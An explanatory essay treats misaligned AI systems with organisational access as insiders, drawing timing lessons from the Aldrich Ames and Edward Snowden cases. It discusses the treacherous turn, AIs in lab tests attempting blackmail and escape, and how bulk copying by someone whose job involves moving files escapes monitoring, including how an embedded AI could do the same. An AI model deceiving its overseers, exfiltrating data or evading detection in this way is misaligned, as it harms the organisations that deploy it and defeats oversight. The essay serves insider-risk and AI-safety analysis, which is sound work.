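# Human insiders as an analogy for AI systems embedded in organisations

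## What an insider is and why AI systems are compared to one

An insider is someone with authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or people. Most insiders do nothing wrong with this access, but a harmful insider misuses it, as Aldrich Ames did when he sold CIA secrets to Moscow. Since 2025 several researchers have extended the term to AI systems, because companies and governments now give some of these systems standing access to documents, messages and tools for office work. A system with such access is an embedded AI, and it is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer or the organisation using it did not intend.

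The comparison reflects a disagreement about how much a misaligned AI would know about real institutions. Some people expect it to know so little that its first harmful plans would fail visibly, giving everyone else time to react. Others think a normal deployment would give the AI most of the knowledge it lacked, much as an ordinary job did for Ames and for Edward Snowden, the contractor who copied files in bulk from the US National Security Agency.

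### The dispute over visible early failure

A visible early failure is a first attempt that goes wrong because whoever made it does not understand the setting, and that exposes them as a result. An early form of the dispute concerned the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and drops the pretence once nobody can stop it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find human values easier to learn than to fake, because keeping up lies soon gets complicated. According to LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, some people call Goertzel's alternative the "sordid stumble".

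Goertzel wrote about the difficulty of lying. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a slightly different argument, about ignorance, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* in November 2023. A chess program can look many moves ahead because it can see the whole board and the rules never change. Running an organisation is different because much of the knowledge that matters is, in Lee's words, "locked up in the brains and private databases" of millions of people and organisations. Lee borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because they lack what the "man on the spot" knows. A plan built on general knowledge therefore needs trial and error, which is slow and usually requires other people's help. The New Atlantis' *AI Can’t Beat Stupid* gives the human example of Vladimir Putin, who planned the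 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone and in secret, and so lacked the information about Ukrainians that the plan depended on.

A plan can fail without anybody noticing. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) addressed this gap in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video-game player who charges in before the rest of the team is ready. An AI plotting against humanity can't learn much of what it needs without experiments, and experiments risk exposure. It also can't wait forever, because people may shut it down or a rival AI may appear. So it has to guess when it is ready, and among many such AIs the most overconfident one attacks first. In titotal's toy model, a thousand AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need. The right answer is ten, and the estimates are centred on it with a standard deviation of two years. The first attack then comes most often at about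 3.8 years. With only ten AIs, it comes most often at about 7.5 years, which is still too early.

If each guess is as likely to be too low as too high, and the guesses are independent, the chance that none of n guesses is too low is (1/2)ⁿ, or roughly one in a thousand for ten AIs and one in eight for three. This result depends heavily on independence. A thousand copies of one model would probably make much the same mistake, so they amount to far fewer than a thousand independent guesses. titotal counts successive versions of a model as separate AIs, which partly addresses this problem, and calls the whole exercise speculation.

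Other writers doubt that there would be visible failures, or that people would respond to them. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* argued that there is only a narrow range of ability between an AI too weak to scare people and one too capable to fail. Someone replied that this was plausible for taking over a country but much less so for killing many people. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online resources of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points to AIs that tried blackmail and escape in laboratory settings, and describes humanity's response as more or less "a collective shrug".

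People on the deployment side start from the fact that an AI needs access to an organisation to do its job there. Older stories of AI takeover also involved such access. In Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, an imaginary company trains a model in a laboratory setting and then puts many copies of it to work on research and development. Some of that access is now routine. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built by staff on GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, may work with the defence department's most sensitive unclassified data. Researchers at the security firm DTEX told CyberScoop that a common way of using Claude Cowork, an Anthropic AI tool, grants it near-total access to the system it runs on.

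This weakens titotal's premise in one respect. An outsider has to probe an organisation to learn about it, and somebody may notice, whereas an embedded AI reads the files as part of its task. titotal was also writing about world conquest, which takes far more knowledge than a single theft or leak from one office. Of Lee's brains and private databases, deployment gives the AI access to the databases but to little of what is in people's brains. Human cases can help to settle how much of that remaining knowledge a harmful act requires and how long a newcomer takes to acquire it.

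### Definitions of an insider

Official definitions agree that an insider has access. They have differed about intent, and some of them have changed.

The US government set up its National Insider Threat Task Force after WikiLeaks released thousands of classified documents. The task force defines an insider threat as someone who misuses or betrays, "wittingly or unwittingly", their authorised access to a government resource. This includes people whom an adversary has deceived into helping. *Insider Threat Mitigation* quotes the task force's wider definition of an "insider" as any person with authorised access to an organisation's resources, including its personnel, facilities and networks.

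CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has studied insiders since 2001, has used both narrow and broad definitions. In *Insider Threat Study*, which examined fraud in the US financial sector, Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) counted only the "malicious insider": a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who intentionally exceeded or misused access and thereby damaged the organisation's information or systems. They noted that Predd and colleagues had proposed a broader definition in 2008 that covers people who do damage by accident. CERT's general guidance later adopted a broader definition too. In the seventh edition of the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) define insider threat as the potential for someone with access to use it harmfully, "either maliciously or unintentionally".

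Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) changed its definition of an insider most sharply. The old definition was a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, which excluded both honest and careless staff. Since May 2023 the NPSA has defined an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. It uses a separate term, "insider event", for harmful activity, whether intentional or not. The NPSA explained that its own research showed that unintentional acts do harm, that most definitions in the literature are based on access, and that the old wording had confused everyone inside an organisation with the few who threaten it.

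The new British wording includes knowledge as well as access. So does the American wording in *Defining Insider Threats*, a page by the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which describes insiders as able to do harm through their "authorized access or understanding" of an organisation. Both someone who knows the organisation's weak points and someone who sends a confidential document to a competitor by mistyping an address count as insiders.

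The narrow definitions, which cover only deliberate harm, are more useful for the dispute about ignorance. An insider might not know enough about an organisation to harm it deliberately, but accidents such as mistyping an email address require little knowledge of it. Some older collections of cases also contain deliberate harm, including the NPSA's studies of 2009 and 2013, which used its old definition. The wide definitions let a security officer treat an AI as a possible source of insider harm without first deciding whether an AI can intend anything.

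Most of these definitions still refer to a "person" or an "individual". Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer proposed "entity" instead in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a January 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. They developed the idea in a longer paper, *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025). In June 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment on 16 models from several developers, and its *Agentic Misalignment* describes some of the results as "malicious insider behaviors". Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also compared AI systems to insiders that year. In June 2026 Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network published another version of the comparison, as did the intelligence scholar Melissa Graves in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, an article in the online magazine Lawfare (Graves,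 2026).

### Situated knowledge

A hypothetical pump manufacturer is about to bid for a city's water contract, and its most valuable secret this month is the price it will offer. Nora, a new assistant in the sales office, has a desk and a log-in, but she would need to know several things about the firm to sell the price to a rival without getting caught.

1. Where the asset is. The price sits in a spreadsheet, in a folder that still carries the name of a project from four years ago.
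2. How procedures run. The staff manual requires two managers to check each bid. In practice one of them does it.
3. Who trusts whom. The head of sales will answer any question from the bid coordinator and wonders why when somebody else asks.
4. What gets noticed. Nobody thinks twice about a sales assistant opening the file in the week before a deadline. In a quiet month a colleague might mention it.
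5. Who outside would want it. Three rivals are bidding, and at least one of them would ring the police if a stranger offered it the number.

All this is situated knowledge, meaning knowledge of one particular place. An engineer with thirty years at another pump company would have little of it on her first day. Some acts require only part of it. For example, an angry employee who only wants to delete the bid folder doesn't need to know about the rivals.

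An embedded AI with Nora's log-in would probably find the spreadsheet sooner than she would. It could read the manual, and it might gather from old message threads that the second manager never replies. Enough mail would also reveal the coordinator's standing with the head of sales. But probably nobody has written down what would make a colleague suspicious in a quiet month. That is unrecorded knowledge, the part of situated knowledge that exists only in people's heads and habits. The line between recorded and unrecorded knowledge isn't sharp, because text can carry some of what nobody spells out. The blog Wyclif's Dust points out that people who read an internet forum develop an inarticulate sense of its culture. Still, much of the tacit knowledge in a job probably never gets into text.

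Whether an insider's failure is visible depends partly on what she doesn't know. If Nora doesn't know where the price is, she looks in the wrong folder, finds nothing, and nobody finds out. If she misjudges what her colleagues notice, or which rival would call the police, she gets caught. So the mistakes most likely to expose an insider come largely from lacking the kind of knowledge that documents contain least of. This is a point in favour of Lee and titotal that holds even with access to the files.

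### What the timing of a case can show

Case files seldom record how long an insider took to learn how the organisation worked, but they often give the dates when the person started the job and committed the first harmful act. The time between these dates, called the hire-to-act interval, is the longest the insider could have spent learning before that act.

Let L be the time a person needs to learn enough for the act to come off. Let M be the time until motive onset, the moment when the person first wants to do harm. Count both from the day of hiring, and let A be the time of the act itself. Someone who carries out a harmful act successfully must by then have had both the knowledge and the wish, so

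A ≥ max(L, M).

The act cannot come before the later of the two, so the time needed to learn enough (L) is at most the time from hire to act (A). This limit holds only for acts that worked, at least for a while, because a person can try too soon, with A smaller than L, and fail.

How close the limit comes to L depends on M. Suppose a bookkeeper knows enough to divert payments after three months, falls into debt in her fifth year and starts stealing in month 62. The interval is 62 months, although she needed only three to learn how. Real averages probably include gaps of this kind. In the fraud cases that Cummings and colleagues studied, more than five years passed on average between hiring and the start of the fraud, yet very few of the culprits held technical jobs or used explicitly technical means. They seem unlikely to have spent most of that time learning how to commit the fraud.

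People who took the job in order to misuse it have M = 0. Their interval contains only learning and any later wait for an opportunity or instructions, so it is much closer to L. A misaligned AI whose aims date from its training would also have M = 0 at deployment. These human cases are the most informative, but Martin and Mercer note that deliberate infiltration is less common and that most known insiders became active only after joining.

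Many insiders changed jobs within an organisation and did their harm from a later post that gave them the relevant access, so the date of hiring is sometimes the wrong starting point for measuring how long they took to act. The post-to-act interval runs from the start of that later post. It puts an upper limit on the time the person needed to learn the new job, but doesn't measure what they already knew. An officer who begins spying six months into a new post may have spent the previous fifteen years learning how the agency works.

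## Aldrich Ames: nineteen months in a sensitive post

Aldrich Ames had worked full-time for the CIA for 23 years when he first offered its secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, on 16 April 1985. He had spent only the last 19 months in the post that made those secrets so valuable. The main public account of the case is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994). It relies heavily on a longer inquiry by the CIA Inspector General, who issued an unclassified abstract in October 1994. The two accounts agree on nearly everything, but neither is a fully independent check on the other because both rest on much the same files and on interviews with Ames himself.

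### Counting the time

Ames's father worked in the CIA's operations directorate, and Ames spent three summers at the agency from 1957, marking classified documents for filing. He returned full-time as a clerk-typist in 1962, in February according to the Senate staff and in June according to the Inspector General. He later trained as an operations officer, someone who recruits and manages agents. His first posting, to Turkey, went badly, and from 1972 he worked mainly on Soviet cases in Washington, New York and Mexico City. In September 1983 he became chief of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, where his job was to judge whether the CIA's Soviet sources were genuine and whether anyone had given them away.

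| Counted from | Time to the first offer, 16 April 1985 | Time to the largest disclosure, 13 June 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time hiring, February 1962 | 23 years 2 months | 23 years 4 months |
| Counterintelligence post, September 1983 | 19 months | 21 months |
| First thought of espionage, December 1984 to February 1985 | 2 to 4 months | 4 to 6 months |

The hire-to-act interval of 23 years is nearly useless here. The post-to-act interval of 19 months is a much tighter limit, but Ames had no wish to spy for most of that time either. The motive onset, M, came 15 to 17 months after he took the post in September 1983, and the act followed at 19 months. He may have needed anywhere from almost no time to the full 19 months to learn enough in the new post.

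Any deliberate learning Ames still had to do must have fit into the two to four months after his motive arose. He described this period as one of debt, worry and planning. The only delay he mentioned came from other people. A Soviet embassy official he had been having lunch with withdrew in December 1984, and the colleague that official suggested, an arms control specialist named Sergey Chuvakhin, was slow to agree to a meeting.

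### What the post supplied and what the career supplied

The branch job gave Ames access to all CIA operations involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. When he decided to hand over the names of sources, he gathered the papers from his own desk. Anyone else appointed to the branch would have had the same access, whatever they had done before.

Ames also had an approved reason to meet Soviet officials. From March 1984 he used a false name and job to help a CIA field office in Washington assess embassy staff as possible recruits. His immediate supervisor, the field office and the FBI all agreed to this. The work wasn't really part of his branch job, and senior managers in his division later said that they had not known about the meetings and would have forbidden them for someone with such sensitive access. Ames told the CIA Inspector General that these approved meetings had helped to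 lower his inhibitions about spying.

His years on Soviet cases had taught him how to make the offer. On 16 April he walked into the Soviet embassy and gave the duty officer an envelope addressed to the man he knew to be the senior KGB officer there. It contained

- a note describing two or three Soviets who had volunteered to work for the CIA,
- a page from his division's internal directory with his own name highlighted,
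- an alias that he had used with Soviet officials earlier in his career, and
- a request for $50,000.

The CIA believed that the KGB itself had sent these volunteers, so Ames reasoned that naming them would do the CIA little harm. The KGB did not know that the CIA believed this, so the names would look like real secrets and prove that he was an insider. He also expected the KGB to keep his identity within a small circle and not to press him for more after a single deal. In an interview in jail in August 1994, he told the committee's chairman, Dennis DeConcini, that not every operations officer would have known the KGB well enough to count on this.

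The division between post and career is less clear than this suggests. The suspicious volunteers had turned up only in 1984, so Ames must have learned about them in the new job. He probably brought from his earlier career a sense of how the letter would look to the person opening it. Even some of that was in the CIA's files. He was confident that the KGB wouldn't pressure him partly because the CIA had obtained the KGB's written guidance to its stations. An embedded AI with the same files could have read that guidance too, although it is hard to say whether it would have drawn the same conclusion without Ames's years of dealing with Soviet officials.

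### The disclosure of 13 June

The KGB paid the $50,000 on 17 May. Ames said that he had meant to stop there. Yet on 13 June, without prompting or any promise of more money, he met Chuvakhin again and handed over five to seven pounds of copied documents, which identified more than ten top-level CIA and FBI sources. Frederick Hitz, the Inspector General, said in a statement appended to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of Investigation* (1994) that Ames gave information on 36 cases that month. The figures needn't conflict, because the CIA's cases also included people it had not fully recruited. The Soviet authorities eventually executed ten of the sources Ames betrayed.

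This second act did far more harm than the April letter, and it seems to have needed less skill. By then the KGB knew who he was and had given him a go-between. He had the documents, and he knew that guards no longer inspected what staff carried out of the building, which a new employee would probably have noticed within weeks. He also learned from the files who might expose him. Several of the sources were KGB officers, and he named them partly because one of them might hear about him and warn the CIA.

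Even so, Ames misjudged his own employer. He had last taken a polygraph, or lie-detector test, in 1976, and in 1985 he wasn't expecting another one soon. In 1986 the CIA began a programme of tests every five years, and it called him in that May. He was "very anxious and tremendously worried", and he said afterwards that he might not have started spying had he known he would be tested. Lee and titotal expect this sort of ignorance to trip up a newcomer, but Ames had it after 23 years in the organisation. The examiner noticed a reaction to a question about approaches by foreign intelligence services, accepted his explanation and passed him. The FBI re-examined the charts in 1993 and concluded that nobody had ever resolved the signs of deception.

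### The CIA notices

Ames's April approach and June disclosure both worked at the first attempt, so there was no early failure to see. The damage became visible within months.

The KGB arrested the sources quickly. In September 1985 the CIA learned that it had lost one in Moscow. In October it heard that another had gone home on leave and not come back, and in January 1986 that the Soviets had taken a third into custody. Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA officer who had also gone to the KGB, had caused some of the losses, but he had known nothing about these three. By the end of 1985 the division responsible for Soviet operations understood that Howard couldn't have caused all the losses. Of more than 20 operations that the KGB broke up in this period, he could plausibly account for fewer than half. One CIA officer recalled that the Soviets were "wrapping up our cases with reckless abandon".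 Ames's handlers told him they regretted the danger the arrests put him in and that their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

The CIA got a strong warning about six months after the worst act. In January 1986 the division responded by sharply cutting the number of people who could see its Soviet cases. But it didn't know whether a person was responsible, let alone who. The FBI arrested Ames on 21 February 1994, more than eight years later.

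The speed of the arrests made a mole seem less likely to the CIA's counterintelligence officers, who assumed that the KGB would never endanger an agent inside the CIA by seizing everyone he knew about at once. There was also considerable disbelief that the agency could have a mole at all. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence opened its account with the CIA's most senior counterintelligence officer, who told the Senate in November 1985 that the agency had never found a real Soviet mole among its staff and that he doubted it had missed one.

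The losses had plenty of other possible explanations, and investigators took years to work through them.

- **Intercepted communications.** The CIA suspected that the KGB was reading its messages to the field. It ran tests in late 1985 to provoke a reaction and saw none.
- **Poor handling.** A senior official reviewed the lost cases in early 1986 and decided that each could be put down to problems of its own. So many failures in so short a time made coincidence unlikely, but the CIA never quite dropped the idea.
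- **A break-in at the Moscow embassy.** In December 1986 a Marine guard, Clayton Lonetree, confessed to a relationship with the KGB. A fellow guard said that Lonetree had let its officers into the embassy, and later took this back. The CIA's investigators spent until August 1987 ruling it out.
- **Stories planted by the KGB.** It spread the word that Howard was to blame and made some arrested sources appear to be free and well. In June 1988 it had one of its officers tell the CIA that clumsy spycraft had ruined five of the cases. Analysts took about two years to assess that story.
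- **Other employees.** In 1988 the CIA began investigating an officer who was spending far more than his salary. After about a year it turned out that his spouse had inherited money.

Meanwhile, the alarm faded. New Soviet cases seemed to be surviving in 1986, and some officials later concluded that whatever had caused the losses had stopped. Ames's absence may partly explain why it looked that way. He had left the branch in the autumn of 1985 to study Italian full-time before a posting to Rome, and by his own account he had no access to documents while he was a student. Some of the effect of his absence may have been credited to the new restrictions.

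### From a loss to a name

The CIA noticed its losses long before it began trying to trace them to a person. Its first special task force, set up in October 1986, had four members, two of them brought back from retirement. They searched the failed cases for common features but drew up no formal list of suspects. It took until August 1991 for a joint CIA and FBI unit to establish that 198 employees had had access to the lost cases. The unit picked out 29 of them, including Ames, for closer attention.

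His drinking would not have been enough to identify him as a spy long before that. In Rome a supervisor remembered him being drunk about three times a week, and after one embassy reception he passed out in the street and woke up in hospital. But the CIA Inspector General concluded that alcohol abuse has no predictive connection to espionage, because very few of the many people who drink are spies. If, say, a fifth of the 198 drank too much, picking out the heavy drinkers would still have left about forty names. Several managers also said that Ames didn't stand out, because the directorate had worse drinkers.

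The lost briefcase was also a poor clue. Ames left it on a New York subway train in 1976, with papers inside that could have exposed a Soviet source. The FBI got it back within hours, and he seems to have received only a verbal reprimand. The incident showed that he was careless, but it happened about nine years before he began spying.

Ames earned the best appraisals of his career in New York and good ones in the counterintelligence post, but had poor stretches in Turkey, Mexico City and Rome. Managers saw him as a familiar type, an officer who wouldn't be promoted again, and tended to pass him on to other offices. When a former supervisor asked for him in 1983, his managers in Mexico City didn't object, and his new ones didn't hear about his drinking there. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence found that at least four offices held parts of his personnel record and that the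 CIA looked at each of his problems separately. He never received an official reprimand in 31 years. One colleague told investigators in 1991 that it wouldn't be surprising if Ames turned out to be a spy, then withdrew the remark because Ames didn't fit the profile.

Neither these lapses nor the ones he committed as a spy came from ignorance of the CIA. In October 1990 he missed a KGB meeting because he went to Zurich instead of Vienna, and this didn't expose him either.

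Investigators eventually found Ames through his money. In November 1989 a colleague who knew about the lost cases reported that Ames was living beyond his means. Ames had been telling people that his wife's family was rich, but the colleague knew it wasn't. Ames had just bought a house for $540,000, and the investigator could find no mortgage. The investigator, who had also handled the case of the officer with the inheritance, soon left on a two-month training course. Nobody took over his work, and when he returned his superiors gave him other leads to follow. In April 1991 Ames passed a second polygraph. His examiners had not seen the results of a thorough background check on him. That July a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that the family of Ames's wife was well connected and financially stable.

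In August 1992 the joint unit made its breakthrough by matching deposits in Ames's bank accounts to the dates of his meetings with Chuvakhin. Ames had used these approved lunches as cover. He had stopped filing reports on many of them, but the FBI knew of more than 14 between May 1985 and July 1986. The FBI wasn't certain that he was a spy until September 1993, when it found a note to the Russians in his rubbish. The Inspector General estimated that the neglect of the financial inquiry alone delayed his identification by at least two years. The Inspector General also wrote that Ames lasted so long because the search was inadequate, not because he was "careful and crafty".

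The Ames case is only partly encouraging for anyone who expects a harmful insider to give itself away. A better search would probably have caught Ames years earlier, but it would not have saved most of the sources he named in June 1985, because the KGB had begun arresting them before the CIA knew it had anything to search for.

### How much the case can bear

The Ames case disproves any rule that an insider's first serious attempt must fail where others can see it. It doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, because the known cases aren't a representative sample. A spy whose first letter went to the wrong person would have had a much shorter career and left less to report, and spies whom nobody has caught don't appear in the files at all.

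Some of the timing also depends on Ames's own account, and he had reasons to shade the truth. He told DeConcini he had made it very clear to the KGB that the April offer was a single transaction, but he told the FBI that, looking back, he had left it open so that the KGB would expect more. Some of his dates also differ from the official ones. He put the big disclosure at about 17 June, while the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence dates it to the 13th. The committee and the Inspector General both say he first considered espionage between December 1984 and February 1985, but in the transcript of the jail interview he says February and March, which would leave at most eleven weeks between the idea and the April offer. He might equally have had the idea much earlier, perhaps when he began lunching with Soviet officials in 1984, and preferred not to say so.

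The 19-month figure is better supported. The CIA knew when it had appointed Ames, and the FBI's record of his meetings from May 1985 fits with an approach in April. The post-to-act interval is a practical measure because it can be calculated without knowing what the insider was thinking. But Ames came to the post after years of work on Soviet cases. An officer new to the subject might have needed longer than 19 months to write the April letter, or might have skipped it and gone straight to the documents on the desk.

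## Edward Snowden: copying in bulk with an administrator's access

Edward Snowden was a systems administrator, one of the people who keep an organisation's computers running. He worked through private contractors for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. He moved to an NSA site in Hawaii at the end of March 2012 and, by the official account, began copying classified files in bulk from a computer network on 12 July, only about 15 weeks later. In May 2013 he flew to Hong Kong, where he met the journalists who published stories based on the files.

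Most of the dates come from the *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) by the House Intelligence Committee, which had also reported on Ames in 1994. The review is weaker evidence than the Ames inquiries, because the committee did not interview Snowden, his co-workers and supervisors, or anyone the Justice Department might call as a witness at his trial. To learn what the co-workers and supervisors had said, its staff interviewed officials who had read reports of other people's interviews with them. The dates are more reliable, because the committee took most of them from a timeline that the NSA had compiled.

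Many people think Snowden's disclosures did more good than harm. Whether they are right doesn't affect the measurement of how long he took, which requires only that he used his access for something the NSA had forbidden.

### Fifteen weeks, give or take

Snowden already had experience with this kind of work when he arrived in Hawaii. He had done technical support for the CIA, first as a contractor and from August 2006 as an employee. In May 2009 he moved to NSA contract work with a company that Dell bought that year. The House Intelligence Committee describes his duties in Hawaii as similar to those of his previous three years with Dell. The intelligence blog Electrospaces, in *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019), quotes Snowden as saying he could do the job in his sleep.

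Snowden probably knew the NSA itself less well than the three years suggest. He spent little more than a year of that time at NSA sites, in Japan, and returned to the United States in September 2010. The CIA then refused him access to its information, so Dell found him a job that required no security clearance, and he later took four months' medical leave. He seems to have been away from the NSA's systems for about 18 months when he arrived in Hawaii.

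Snowden may also have begun copying before 12 July. In August 2013 officials and other sources told Reuters that he had begun in April 2012, within weeks of the move. The Star published the story as *Snowden downloaded NSA secrets while working for Dell, sources say* (2013), and a fuller version in China Daily (2013) added that some of the April material concerned data from undersea cables. The committee had three more years to investigate, which is a reason to prefer its July date.

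Snowden's own objection would make the date later. In *Working Thread* (2016), a page-by-page review of the committee's findings, the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who writes as emptywheel, notes that he has described the July downloading as part of his job, which included transferring documents from Maryland to Hawaii. If that is right, the first clear misuse came after that downloading, but almost certainly no later than the start of December 2012, when he first wrote to the journalist Glenn Greenwald.

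| Counted from | To April 2012 (Reuters) | To 12 July 2012 (the committee) | To early December 2012 (first approach to a journalist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA employment, August 2006 | 5 years 8 months | 5 years 11 months | 6 years 4 months |
| NSA contract work, May 2009 | 2 years 11 months | 3 years 2 months | 3 years 7 months |
| Hawaii post, end of March 2012 | a month or less | 15 weeks | 8 months |

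Even the longest post-to-act interval here is less than half of Ames's 19 months.

### Copying without choosing

Unlike Ames, who had to know which items mattered when he wrote his first letter to the KGB, Snowden did not need to choose what to take. The House Intelligence Committee found that he used automatic downloading software, which the NSA made available to administrators for legitimate work, and that he collected whatever the software could reach instead of looking for files about privacy. The committee judged that none of his methods of gathering files required advanced computer skills. It put the total at about 1.5 million documents.

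Besides the 1.5 million documents, Snowden downloaded 374,000 blank ones from an Army message system, according to a footnote. This is the best evidence that he didn't choose the documents one by one, because he wouldn't have copied the blank ones if he had opened each file first.

The committee thinks even Snowden probably does not know everything he took. That would probably be true even if he had taken far fewer documents. Looking at a tenth of the committee's figure, 150,000 documents, for one minute each would have taken him 2,500 hours, or more than 60 full working weeks. He had about 44 weeks between 12 July and his flight to Hong Kong.

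Snowden insists in his memoir, *Permanent Record*, that he started by reading, to find out whether a system of mass surveillance existed, and only later copied. This needn't contradict the committee, since a person can read some hundreds of documents closely and copy hundreds of thousands. But the documents were hard to understand. In passages that Electrospaces quotes, he describes finding names of programmes without explanations and explanations without names, and being unable to tell whether a system was working or was only something somebody hoped to build. In the week before the journalists came to Hong Kong, he was still sorting the archive in his hotel room and writing glossaries of abbreviations for them. When the comedian John Oliver asked him in 2015 whether he had read every document, he answered that he understood what he had turned over.

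The journalists did much of the remaining work. In emptywheel's *Snowden Needs a Better Public Interest Defense* (2019), Wheeler, who handled some of the files herself, describes a rigorous process for deciding what to publish. By Electrospaces' count, the process took a dozen journalists and their assistants more than five years. They still made mistakes, such as wrongly reporting in early stories that the NSA had direct access to the servers of Google and Facebook. Much of the material was also of little interest to anyone. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Snowden Ten Years Later*, recalls that most of the small part he saw was "surprisingly banal", with weekly reports and slides from status meetings. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of the committee's total.

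Bulk copying therefore changes what an insider has to learn during L, the time needed to learn enough for the act. Snowden only had to know how to copy the files and escape with them. He could understand them later or leave that to other people.

An insider can also use copied files to learn about the organisation. According to the committee, Snowden found an NSA recruitment test and its answers among his downloads, and used them to pass the test in September 2012. The journalist Barton Gellman, who received one of the archives from Snowden, doubts this because the military routinely gives the same exam to new recruits and Snowden had years of experience. The committee also says that Snowden searched the drives of people involved in a hiring decision about him.

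Copying in bulk works only for some kinds of harm, such as a leak or a theft, where somebody else can look for the valuable part later. It would be little use to a person who wanted to divert a payment without the accounts department noticing, or to persuade a manager to approve something.

### Why the copying looked routine

An insider who can't tell which files are valuable has to copy them in bulk. If one document in a thousand is valuable, he has to copy about a thousand to get it. In most jobs somebody would notice copying on that scale. Snowden's job included moving large numbers of files between the NSA's internal servers, and the House Intelligence Committee found that for this reason the quantities he copied set off no alerts for abnormal traffic.

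Officials told NPR much the same in September 2013. One explained that people had seen Snowden moving documents, "but it was his job" (GBH, *Officials*, 2013). He needed no special knowledge to find the leaked files, because they were in a shared location that anyone with the right top-secret clearance could open. The agencies had set up such places after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they concluded that they had been sharing too little.

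Snowden was also lucky to work at the Hawaii site, which had not yet received a system to alert supervisors when someone opened large numbers of highly classified documents, according to a New York Times report summarised by GBH (2013).

In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden was using far more storage than most employees and asked what he was doing. Snowden gave an answer that fitted his duties, and the colleague apparently did not pursue it. Snowden's memoir may describe the same episode. As Electrospaces retells it, a complaint about storage gave him the idea of sharing his collection with the office, and his boss then approved a system called Heartbeat. It gathered documents from several agencies' networks so that Hawaii would still have them if its cable to headquarters failed.

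Snowden writes that nearly all the documents he disclosed came to him through Heartbeat. Wheeler, in emptywheel's *Snowden Needs a Better Public Interest Defense, Part I*, expects prosecutors would challenge this claim in detail, because the exceptions are important. If it is even half true, his employer had authorised much of the collecting, and the misuse was in what he did with the documents.

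Parts of the operation still took local knowledge. Snowden knew what the network recorded about its users, and he had to get files out of a guarded building. The committee also says that he persuaded several colleagues to lend him access he lacked, so he must have had some idea who would agree. One of them later lost his clearance. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers. He could copy in bulk without learning what the files contained, but he still had to know what people would notice and what systems would detect. His job helped with that as well, because he looked after the systems.

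Nora, the new assistant at the imaginary pump company, could in principle copy the whole shared drive and let a rival search it for the bid price, but this would stand out because sales assistants don't normally copy whole drives. The technician who makes the company's backups could do it unnoticed, because copying drives is part of the job. An embedded AI that indexes or moves files could also copy in bulk without standing out, while one that only drafts letters would be as conspicuous as Nora.

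### The server crash of June 2012

Within his first three months in Hawaii, Snowden tried to close a security hole on a group of classified servers by installing a patch, a small software update. The servers crashed, and several NSA sites lost network access. A senior technical support manager emailed a number of administrators to ask who had done it, with a sarcastic remark about testing patches first. Snowden replied to everyone, accused the manager of finger-pointing, and copied in the deputy head of the NSA's technical services directorate, who was several levels further up.

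The email got him into more trouble than the crash. The official who managed the contract from Washington told him that no contractor may ever call out a government manager, and that he should have gone to the managers at his own site. He apologised the following Monday. The manager accepted the apology and explained that he had objected to who received the email, not to its content.

The rebuke came on 22 June, and the House Intelligence Committee dates the start of the mass copying to 20 days later. The committee does not mention anyone watching him more closely in between. Administrators crash servers fairly often, and managers, not security staff, deal with rude emails. His colleagues learned that he could be careless and touchy, but they could not have predicted the copying from that.

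The patch incident differs somewhat from the visible early failure that Lee and titotal have in mind, because the patch was not an attempt at harm. It also wasn't purely a newcomer's mistake. In 2006, about three months into his job at the CIA, Snowden had bypassed his supervisors and taken a complaint to one of the agency's ten most senior executives. A later CIA supervisor recorded six counselling sessions with him in seven months. Snowden may have understood the chain of command and disliked it.

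A failure in his plan itself went undetected. He wrote to Greenwald in December 2012, but Greenwald had trouble setting up encrypted communication and nothing came of it. In January Snowden turned to the film-maker Laura Poitras instead. His last employer, Booz Allen Hamilton, began looking for him on 3 June 2013, the Monday after his leave ran out, and reported him to the NSA on 5 June. Greenwald's first story appeared the same day, nearly 11 months after 12 July 2012.

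### The committee and its critics

The House Intelligence Committee was openly hostile to Snowden. It adopted the findings unanimously in September 2016, and its chairman, Devin Nunes, called him a traitor in a committee statement. The committee's critics also had a stake in the matter. Gellman had published stories from the archive, and Greenwald and Poitras had helped to found The Intercept.

Gellman attacked the short summary that came out first. It listed six examples of Snowden's dishonesty, and Gellman called four of them "egregiously false". For instance, the committee said that Snowden never earned a high school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen the official test report, which gave Snowden 3,550 points when he needed 2,250. The Intercept noted that the full version, which appeared that December, included some contrary evidence that the summary had left out. These criticisms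 are a reason to be careful with the committee's picture of Snowden's character, but they don't change any of the dates.

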